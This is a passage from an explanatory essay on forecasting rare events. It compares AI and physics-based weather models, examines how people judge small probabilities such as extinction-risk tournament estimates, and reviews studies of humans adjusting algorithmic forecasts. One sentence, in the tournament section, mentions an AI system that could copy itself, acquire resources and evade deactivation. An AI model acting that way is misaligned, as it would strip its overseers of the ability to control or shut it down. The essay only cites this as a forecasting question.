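| Type of record | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, beyond the old record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
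| Heat, at least two local standard deviations beyond it | 55–62% | 26–46% |
| Cold, beyond the old record | 34–41% | 9–17% |

Results for wind were less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the models improved on ECMWF by 16–19%, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of the three better models, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse than ECMWF on the most extreme wind records.

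The growing advantage of AI forecasts on deeper heat records reflects fewer false alarms more than better prediction of record heat, so it is weak evidence against a cap on AI forecasts. Two days ahead, the ECMWF ensemble gave the deepest heat records about eight times too much probability. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement at the old record came from cases where no record fell. When a record did fall, its forecasts scored 3% worse than ECMWF's on the ordinary CRPS. Avoiding false alarms is still valuable, because people stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong. For the deepest cold records, WeatherNext 2 did better on the events themselves, roughly halving ECMWF's error.

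The ECMWF ensemble gave record heat too little probability in one study and far too much in the other. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different grids, thresholds and reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that part of the AI advantage may come from their use of ERA5 to define the records. A physics-based model whose typical climate is slightly warmer than ERA5's in some places would appear to forecast too many records there.

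### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because intense winds occupy a small area and are easy to smooth away. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. They could score 41 of the 2025 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave more probability to the storm's actual positions than the ECMWF ensemble did for about 90% of these, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm.

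Neither AI model did as well on intensity. Both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while ECMWF's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles' spread also had calibration errors. The track scores counted only ensemble members in which software could find the storm. The study also included no cases where a forecast cyclone failed to form, so it can't show whether the models raise too many false alarms.

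The results on tracks are consistent with the experiment with missing cyclones. Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's track depends largely on the surrounding winds, which aren't rare. Their models forecast tracks about equally well with or without strong cyclones in the training data. An emergency manager could reasonably use an AI ensemble to decide which stretch of coast to warn, but should also look at a physics-based forecast when deciding how strong a storm to prepare for.

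### How much of the case against AI survives

Some AI weather models can now forecast heat beyond local records. In two studies, probabilistic models did this better than a leading physics-based ensemble. But when a deterministic model forecasts a value just below the record, the chance of breaking the record can still be large, so that forecast alone shouldn't reassure anyone.

The earlier ranking of deterministic models is less certain for temperature than for wind. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's starting estimates, a common practice meant to be fair to both. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same reference and using each reference in turn. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had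 the smallest errors against the starting estimates. For wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors against either reference. But among wind records that both models had forecast, the AI models did better against ERA5.

The result of the cyclone experiment still largely holds. Averaging can't explain it, since the models that failed had the same design as those that succeeded and differed only in their training data. The later studies didn't repeat the test, because they didn't remove extremes from the training data. But the experiment covers only one deterministic model and one type of storm, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models may be able to learn other extremes from weaker examples. The most useful next experiment would be to retrain a probabilistic model without the strongest cyclones or heatwaves.

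The evidence for probabilistic models is also limited. Both studies of record heat cover 2022 and include WeatherNext 2, so they aren't fully independent, and neither tests rainfall. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Neither study evaluated the further corrections and human forecasters' judgement that may go into a weather service's final forecast.

### From next week's record to the chance per year

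All these tests start from measurements of the atmosphere. A few days before a record, those measurements often already include the hot air or the growing storm, and the model has to predict how it will develop. But someone designing a flood barrier needs to know the chance per year of a flood higher than any so far. For that, a model has to generate the storms itself, as often as the real climate would. There is also little data to check the estimate against, since an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year has only a 4% chance of occurring at a given site in 40 years of data.

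Sun and colleagues warn that AI emulators of the climate may fail at this second task even when they simulate thousands of years. If a model can't learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones, a longer simulation won't correct its estimate of how often the strongest occur. The emulator that Lancelin and colleagues used to guide a physical model had a similar problem with heat waves.

Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence that a model has learned the physics it would need to forecast record-breaking weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained AI models to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because small errors grow explosively when the equations run in reverse. Yet one model was skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The models also lacked the butterfly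 effect, the very rapid growth of tiny errors in the starting state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both results to training data that leave out small, fast motions, and they think the same omission makes the forecasts more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that AI can generate extremes beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall model trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods in its dataset, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm, and many went beyond the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity left in the training data. But each version started from the real storm's initial rainfall, and the researchers set the model to produce an extreme storm. Like the hurricane Hakim and Agrawal manufactured, the test doesn't establish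 how often such storms would occur.

Climate change makes the frequency of record-breaking weather even harder to estimate, because the future climate may respond to conditions that no archive contains. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from forecasting rare weather, and notes that the best AI forecasts still rely on physics-based models for their training data and usually their starting conditions. A weather service that stopped maintaining its physics-based model because an AI ensemble scored better would eventually make the AI forecasts worse too.

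For the engineer, the probability that run 201 will fail is an estimate of the second kind, made before there is anything to measure. Once the run has started and the temperature is rising, a model could use the sensor readings to forecast whether the machine will overheat.

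## How well people judge small probabilities

When a model has no data on an event, the person reviewing its estimate often has none either. Review can still help if the reviewer has information the model lacked, for instance that the technician who swapped the component after run 150 had never done that job before. The reviewer may also notice that the estimate rests on a misreading of the question. But a reviewer who raises an estimate from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 325 only because the first figure feels too low is relying on intuition about small probabilities, and the evidence that this intuition is reliable is mixed.

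### Months of argument about extinction

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October and asked for the chance of global disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates:

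| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Participants explained their reasoning to one another and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Some later blamed the format in comments under the announcement. One said they had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another thought live calls would have worked better than comment threads.

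A second project allowed more time and had much the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. One group started at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the two sides came to understand each other's arguments but converged very little. The institute's abstract gives 20% and 0.12%, which still differ by a factor of about 170.

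The 22 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. The best one would close the gap by only about one percentage point, averaged over its possible outcomes. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, but they gave that only about a 1% chance. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. So a good part of the 250-fold disagreement was about timing, which estimates for 2100 alone don't show.

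None of this shows who is right. Some of the gap in the tournament may come from who took part. One commenter quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, although judging those risks takes different knowledge. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. A reviewer with a strong view on that would push every small probability in the same direction, whichever AI produced it.

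### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule.

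Both groups gave low probabilities to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
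| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four of these outcomes depended on how fast AI improved after 2022, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Any one of them alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

The climate questions give another reason for caution about the experts' lead. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they did better on AI, where change was fast, and worse on green technology, where it was slow. We would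 see this pattern if the experts expected rapid progress in general rather than having special knowledge of AI.

The institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so accuracy on these questions does not show whose extinction estimates to trust.

Further outcomes will help less than one might hope. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

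People have continued to underestimate AI progress, at least in forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. The institute's finding of likely parity in July 2026 isn't yet a clear win for AI, but it makes the two later dates look much too late. AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, so a human reviewer and an AI system could easily agree on a figure that is too low.

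### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about extinction in two ways. One version asked for a percentage. The other asked for odds ("1 in some number") and included examples of very unlikely events. According to commenters under the announcement, estimates in the odds version were six orders of magnitude lower, a shift that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

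The answer format may explain some of this. People who think in percentages tend to stay between 1 and 99, so 1% can feel like the lowest answer short of "impossible". They see long odds mostly in lotteries, where one in a million is ordinary.

The examples may have acted as anchors. Someone who has just read several tiny probabilities will probably give another one, whether answering in percentages or odds. The experiment changed the form and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. One commenter proposed a version that could, in which people answering in percentages would see the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, given as 0.0003%, and people answering in odds would see everyday examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails.

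I think — <br>

that the objection is sound, but it doesn't rescue the percentages. If a few examples can move people's answers by a factor of a million, the answers they gave without the examples can't have rested on much.

The people in the experiment weren't the tournament's forecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. A shift of only three orders of magnitude would turn the superforecasters' 1% into 1 in 100,000. Karger himself says of estimates like these that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

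### Rounding 764,448 forecasts

A reviewer who says only "unlikely" because small probabilities are this unstable risks being misunderstood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

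*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain any information. It used 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions from a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The researchers sorted the forecasts into broad categories like those intelligence analysts use, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. If the distinctions within a category were noise, this rounding would not make the scores worse.

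Rounding forecasts into seven equal categories made the average score 1.8% worse. The loss was largest in the lowest category, from 0 to 14%, where it averaged 32% for all forecasters and 146% for superforecasters. Co-author Jeffrey Friedman told the Early Warning Project, in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, that precision generally helped most with very small probabilities, and that forecasters could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance.

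Part of that pattern comes from measuring the loss as a percentage. If an event has a true probability of 1%, rounding a correct forecast up to 7% raises the expected Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0135, which is 36% worse. If the true probability is 43%, rounding a correct forecast to 50% adds slightly more to the score but makes it only 2% worse, because the score was already high. The result shows that the forecasters' small probabilities contained real information, but it does not show that people judge small probabilities better than middling ones.

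The same draft also weakens the claim about 5% and 2%. The researchers tested the narrower categories that US intelligence adopted in 2015, the lowest of which ran from 0 to 5%. Rounding forecasts within that category slightly improved the average score of forecasters as a whole, which the researchers attribute to a guard against overconfidence. Superforecasters' average loss from this rounding was 27%, but their median loss was only 0.4%.

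The forecasters also had advantages that a reviewer of run 201 lacks. They made their forecasts 72 days before the outcome on average, and many answered dozens of questions. Some had an hour of training, which measurably improved their ability to make fine distinctions. The study is good evidence that such people can tell 1% from 7%, but almost no evidence that they can tell 1 in 325 from 1 in 2,700, since both fall well inside the lowest category.

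### Threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a research group that monitors US democracy, surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026. Its paper *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares their forecasts of six political events that are rare or have no recent precedent with forecasts from three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) and the community on Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

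| Event | Range of the five forecasts |
|---|---|
| A nominee for statewide office blocked or removed from the ballot, 2025–26 | 2–5% |
| Suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court, 2027–28 | 4–11% |
| Espionage Act charges against a journalist, 2027–28 | 13–30% |
| Two or more losing candidates in competitive governor or Senate races refusing to concede in 2026 | 14–42% |
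| An order to federal law enforcement not to enforce a court ruling, 2027–28 | 11–45% |
| A federal investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, 2027–28 | 46–61% |

All six events were unprecedented in the project's record, which covers the period since the start of 2025, but at least two have earlier precedents. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus during the Civil War, and federal prosecutors charged Donald Trump in 2023, when he was a former president from the opposing party. The AI systems' explanations differed over how far back to look, such as whether to take the base rate for prosecutions from the decades since Watergate or from 2025–26 alone.

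The table uses corrected expert forecasts because political scientists have tended to overestimate the chance of bad events. Little examined this record in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, using 82 events from earlier surveys, 73 of them unambiguously bad for democracy. For the 2026 report, Bright Line Watch fitted a smooth curve to past expert medians and outcomes. For a new median, the curve gives roughly how often events with similar medians have happened.

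This correction is a sensible use of a group's track record, but it is least certain for small probabilities. If 20 past events had medians near 10% and none happened, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The correction also assumes that experts are as pessimistic now as they were, and that politics hasn't changed enough to justify their pessimism. Bright Line Watch had no track record for correcting the experts' answers about what would follow if an event occurred. The experts gave a 27% chance that a candidate's refusal to concede would overturn the result if it happened, and Bright Line Watch warns that this is probably too high.

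As of August 2026, none of the six events had an outcome, so nobody could say which forecasts were best. Some of the disagreement may also reflect news that came out between forecasts, since Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August.

The project's wider set of questions did include two events that Metaculus forecasters thought unlikely but that had already happened. The forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–26, and a 13% chance that a government department would award a benefit worth $100 million to a company that had spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty, which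 met the first question's criteria. Preseen and FutureSearch found her candidacy and gave 100% and 99%, while Mantic missed it and gave 24%. FutureSearch also found the contract that settled the second question.

In these cases the AI systems found something that the people had missed, but they also raised false alarms. On four other questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave a high probability on the grounds that existing evidence might already meet the criteria, and Bright Line Watch judged that it didn't. For example, Preseen gave a 98% probability that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus gave 3%.

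Disagreements over what had already happened couldn't affect the questions about 2027–28, where the correlation between Metaculus and the median AI forecast was 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025–26. Among the 2027–28 questions, the correlation was 0.65 for events that hadn't already happened once in 2025–26. With one exception, the median AI forecast was within six percentage points of every Metaculus forecast of 15% or below. At such low probabilities, a six-point gap can still be a large relative difference, since 8% is four times 2%.

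If an AI system gives a surprisingly high estimate for run 201, the reviewer should therefore ask which incident it is based on and check whether that incident meets the definition of a serious failure. This requires only the maintenance log and a clear definition, so a reviewer can do it without being especially good at judging small probabilities.

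## What happens when people adjust a model's estimate

A person should overrule a formula when they learn a decisive fact that it leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. If a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should still predict that he will stay at home. Even a well-made formula may not account for broken legs, because they are so uncommon.

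Meehl still thought formulas usually did at least as well as experts, and most later comparisons have supported that view. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Few facts justify an override as clearly as a broken leg does. The professor may have looked tired at lunch or complained about the last film he saw, and someone could treat either as a reason to override the formula.

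Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, objected to applying group frequencies to individuals. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. This is the reference class problem again, and Allport was right that the individual may differ from the class. But a reviewer who knows only that a case is unique can't tell which way to move the estimate, or how far.

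### How far to move a small estimate

Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer who learns a new fact multiplies the odds of failure by how many times more common that fact is before failures than before clean runs. If first-time technicians swapped the component before 30% of past failures but only 10% of clean runs, the multiplier is three, and learning that a first-timer did the swap raises an estimate of 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 900. To make a failure more likely than not, the fact would have to be about 2,700 times as common before failures as before clean runs, so a fact can be well worth knowing without being a broken leg.

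This also assumes that the estimate doesn't already account for the fact. If a language-model forecaster has read the maintenance log, a reviewer who corrects for the technician may count his effect twice.

The harm from seeing too many exceptions depends on how heavily the mistakes count. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 2,700 for each of 1,000 runs, but in ten of them a fault missing from its data makes the true probability 10%. A reviewer correctly raises those ten estimates to 10%, but also raises the estimates for 90 ordinary runs to 10%. The Brier score gets worse, because each wrong override worsens it by as much as a right one improves it, and there are nine times as many wrong ones.

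The same overrides could still save money. Suppose each one leads to a $10,000 inspection that prevents any failure, and a failure costs $1 million. After paying for the inspections, the reviewer saves an average of $900,000 on the ten faulty runs and loses about $867,000 on the other 90, for a net saving of about $33,000. But 10% is still a poor estimate for the 90 ordinary runs. The reviewer would do better to report a lower probability and argue separately that the inspection is cheap.

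### What demand planners knew

Much of the evidence on adjustment comes from companies that forecast sales. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software produced an initial demand forecast, which the company's planners could change, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average.

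The larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while the smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of a general bias towards optimism.

Large adjustments helped more than small ones, probably because a planner needs a reason to make a big change, such as a promotion next month, but can make a small one just to feel useful. Planners also probably made large adjustments when the software's forecast was far off, which left more error to correct. Small changes made without information add noise. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and a planner moves each forecast up or down by 3 units at random, the average squared error rises from 100 to 109. So a reviewer with no new information about run 201 would not improve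 the estimate by making a bigger change.

The software in these companies was also fairly easy to improve on. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the usual starting point as a simple statistical method applied to a single series. A planner who knew about a promotion had a big advantage over such a method, but someone reviewing a language model's forecast has much less of one if the model was already given the announcement.

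None of these sales forecasts concerned a rare harm, so applying the result to one is an inference. An optimistic adjustment to an estimate of harm lowers it. A reviewer who wants run 201 to start on schedule has a motive to make that adjustment, much as a planner hoping for good sales has a motive to raise the forecast.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent field study, a large retail experiment by Revilla and colleagues. Automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. Human involvement improved accuracy in more stable conditions with long horizons. This complicates the idea that people should step in when conditions become uncertain, since they may not have useful information then either.

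They also describe a study by Fahse and colleagues of bakeries that used AI to forecast the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakeries wasted less, but overall sales fell. Whoever decides how much to bake has to consider the cost of running out as well as the forecast error.

### Judges and child-welfare staff

Bail judges have information that a risk algorithm lacks, since they can hear from the defendant and the lawyers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges use this information well. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would commit misconduct before trial if released. The courts could observe that outcome only for defendants whom judges released, so the researchers developed methods to account for the missing outcomes.

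The researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. There was suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events.

An organisation could reasonably let only its best reviewers override a model, but they are much harder to identify when the events are rare. Pretrial misconduct is common enough for a judge to build up a track record. A reviewer who handles 200 estimates of about 1% will see about two events, too few to show whether the reviewer's changes improved the estimates. The organisation could test the same person on more common precursors of those events, if it assumes that the skill carries over.

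In child-welfare screening, staff used their own information to override some recommendations based on wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a score that estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home. A technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

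The staff could hear what the caller alleged, which the score didn't use, so their decisions didn't depend entirely on the data that the fault had corrupted. The result shows that people can sometimes override a faulty score without knowing why it is wrong, though it doesn't show that each override was right.

For run 201, the equivalent would be a reviewer who inspects the machine instead of rereading the log the AI system used for its estimate. The inference from child welfare is limited, however, because a hotline worker may notice that a low score doesn't fit a frightening call, while a machine in ordinary use may look normal to a reviewer whose screen shows 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in 2,700.

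### Forecasts during an epidemic and a hurricane season

People may also have an advantage when conditions are changing and they understand why. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts by researchers and volunteers with those of an ensemble of models. The people forecast independently, so the study did not test what happens when people adjust a model's estimate.

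Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. A plausible reason is that people could read about new restrictions and changes in behaviour, which could affect cases quickly. Deaths follow infections after a delay, so a model can use cases that have already occurred. The crowd was also overconfident, which would be a serious fault when estimating the chance of an extreme outcome. These were forecasts of weekly numbers during an epidemic that had already begun, not estimates of the chance that one would start.

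Hurricane forecasts come closer to testing the effect of human adjustment. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center see the output of many models before they issue an official forecast, which therefore reflects both the models and human judgement. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that Google DeepMind's model had predicted the tracks of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecasts had. One season contains few independent storms, and better track forecasts are weak evidence of better intensity forecasts.

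In October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, most members of the Google DeepMind ensemble showed the storm reaching Category 5. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, mentioned this in his written discussion but said he wasn't ready to forecast that intensity. He predicted a Category 4 storm. Melissa reached Category 5 before it struck the island.

This case doesn't show that Papin should have followed the model, because choosing it on the basis that the storm became extreme raises the forecaster's dilemma again. A fair test would include every storm for which the ensemble predicted Category 5, including those that stayed weaker. An official forecast of a single intensity also doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought a stronger storm was, and Papin explicitly said that Category 5 was possible.

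### Is the combination better than either one?

Human review can be judged by whether it improves on the AI's estimate or on the person's. Researchers call a combination of person and AI complementary if it beats both working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used this standard in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

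On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something. Most of these experiments predate the current language-model forecasters, and they don't show how people adjust very small probabilities.

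That average is a useful starting assumption, but it covers many ways of combining judgements. Replacing a good estimate with a poor one will reduce accuracy, while averaging two estimates whose errors are partly independent may improve it.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The gain from averaging depends on how strongly the forecasts' errors are correlated. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts halves the mean squared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.96, averaging reduces it by only 2%. AI advice can create shared errors. Chakravorti and colleagues cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which the advice made individuals more accurate but made the group less accurate.

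*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the person doesn't know how good the AI is. If the person knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the person needs a rule for using the AI that improves the forecast even if the AI is as weak as the person thinks possible.

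For forecasts scored by squared error, and errors that follow a bell-shaped curve, such a rule exists only if

γ < δ × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's own forecast explains. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. δ is the lowest value the person considers possible for the covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. γ is the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's.

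The shared errors must be less than a fifth of the AI's assumed link with the truth if the person explains 80% of the variation, but can be up to four fifths of that link if the person explains only 20%. A weak forecaster can therefore safely rely on an AI much more than a strong one can. Byun and Wilder see this as closer to automation than to complementarity, because the reason for using the AI is that the person forecasts poorly.

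If the AI's and the person's errors are negatively correlated, the AI tends to be too low when the person is too high, so their mistakes partly cancel. The condition then holds whenever the AI has at least a known minimum level of skill.

Byun and Wilder then tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on human forecasts from ForecastBench and on predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. On ForecastBench, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, and combining the forecasts was not measurably better than recalibrating the human ones. On the survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced squared error by about 3% compared with the recalibrated human forecasts.

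The ForecastBench figure warrants caution because both the human and AI forecasts did worse than answering 50% every time. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and the AI's had 0.451, compared with 0.25 for constant 50% answers. Human forecasters normally do far better on this benchmark, so the selection or scoring of the data may be unusual. Such large errors could also inflate the correlation.

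Even a correct figure for the correlation between forecasters' errors would be hard to apply to small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives every run a 1 in 325 chance of failure and another gives 1 in 2,700. Both errors are tiny when a run succeeds and nearly 1 when it fails, so their correlation is exactly 1, although one estimate is about eight times the other. For rare events, it is more useful to ask whether the two estimates came from different evidence.

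Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like the human ones by changing the prompt. They asked it to correct likely human mistakes, argue against the obvious answer, or work from limited context. The correlation between the AI's errors and the human ones became negative in only one case, when they asked it to argue against the obvious answer on the survey experiments.

That prompt made the AI less accurate on its own, raising its squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it lowered the combined forecast's error from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The best AI to use alone may therefore not be the best one to give a human reviewer. The gain was small, though, and the same approach on ForecastBench still left a correlation of about 0.5.

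### People who improved on a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from human review. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants were each assigned three games based on real clothing sales. In every round, the player decided how much stock to order, earned money on sales and paid to store what was left.

A standard formula suggested an order. In some games, a language model also proposed an order after seeing the formula's suggestion, and explained why. The score is profit as a share of what a player could earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

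| How the order was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then a person | 0.466 |
| Formula, then a language model | 0.482 |
| Formula, then a language model, with human guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Formula, then a language model, then a person | 0.534 |

The last arrangement, in which people had final authority over each order, did about 10% better than the person without the language model or the language model without the person, whichever was better. That authority seems to have mattered, since people who could only give occasional guidance added nothing on average. Baek and colleagues caution that occasional guidance might help with a stronger model or a better way of passing it on.

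Baek and colleagues found that at least 30–60% of participants, depending on the game, scored higher working with the AI than they would have using the better of their own judgement and the AI's. An average gain alone would not show this, because it could come from weak players copying the AI and strong ones ignoring it, so they compared the spread of scores. For example, if 70% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of the two judgements, but only 10% score that low when working with the AI, at least 60% must have gained from the combination. The average effect was less consistent, with a clear gain in one game and no statistically significant effect in the other two.

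The people helped partly by noticing facts that the formula didn't account for. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The language model sometimes failed to correct for this and followed the formula, while many players noticed and ordered more. Players also responded to jumps in demand and to the seasons, for example by ordering fewer blazers in summer.

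This result is encouraging for human review, but the game made mistakes easy to find. Players saw the outcome of every order and could correct the next one, while the engineer gets no such feedback before run 201. Lost orders also weren't rare. The experiment is better evidence for using a reviewer who can see that the model's assumptions have failed than for using one who just thinks the number should be higher.

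The replication study by Chakravorti and colleagues combined human and algorithmic judgements through a prediction market instead of giving a person the final decision. People and algorithms traded on whether a published finding would hold up in a new study. The algorithms had trained on 402 earlier replications. The researchers tested this approach on 30 findings, five in each of six fields.

The mixed markets matched or beat the algorithm-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five findings, so one surprising result could change the ranking. Because failed replications are common, this is further evidence about ordinary uncertainty rather than rare events.

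### Language models as adjusters

A language model can also adjust an estimate. In a separate test without people, Baek and colleagues compared the inventory formula alone, Google's Gemini 3 Flash alone, and Gemini 3 Flash with permission to override the formula. The prompt listed the formula's assumptions, including stable demand and no lost orders, which gave the model some guidance on when to override it.

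| Situation | Formula | Language model | Language model overriding the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,320 tests | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Delays vary and some orders never arrive | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 |
| Demand trends upwards | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 |
| Demand is stable apart from noise | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 |

Overriding the formula helped most when its assumptions were badly wrong. When they were right, the language model sometimes treated noise as a change in demand and made the result worse. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described the same weakness in clinicians. The model's access to the formula reduced the damage.

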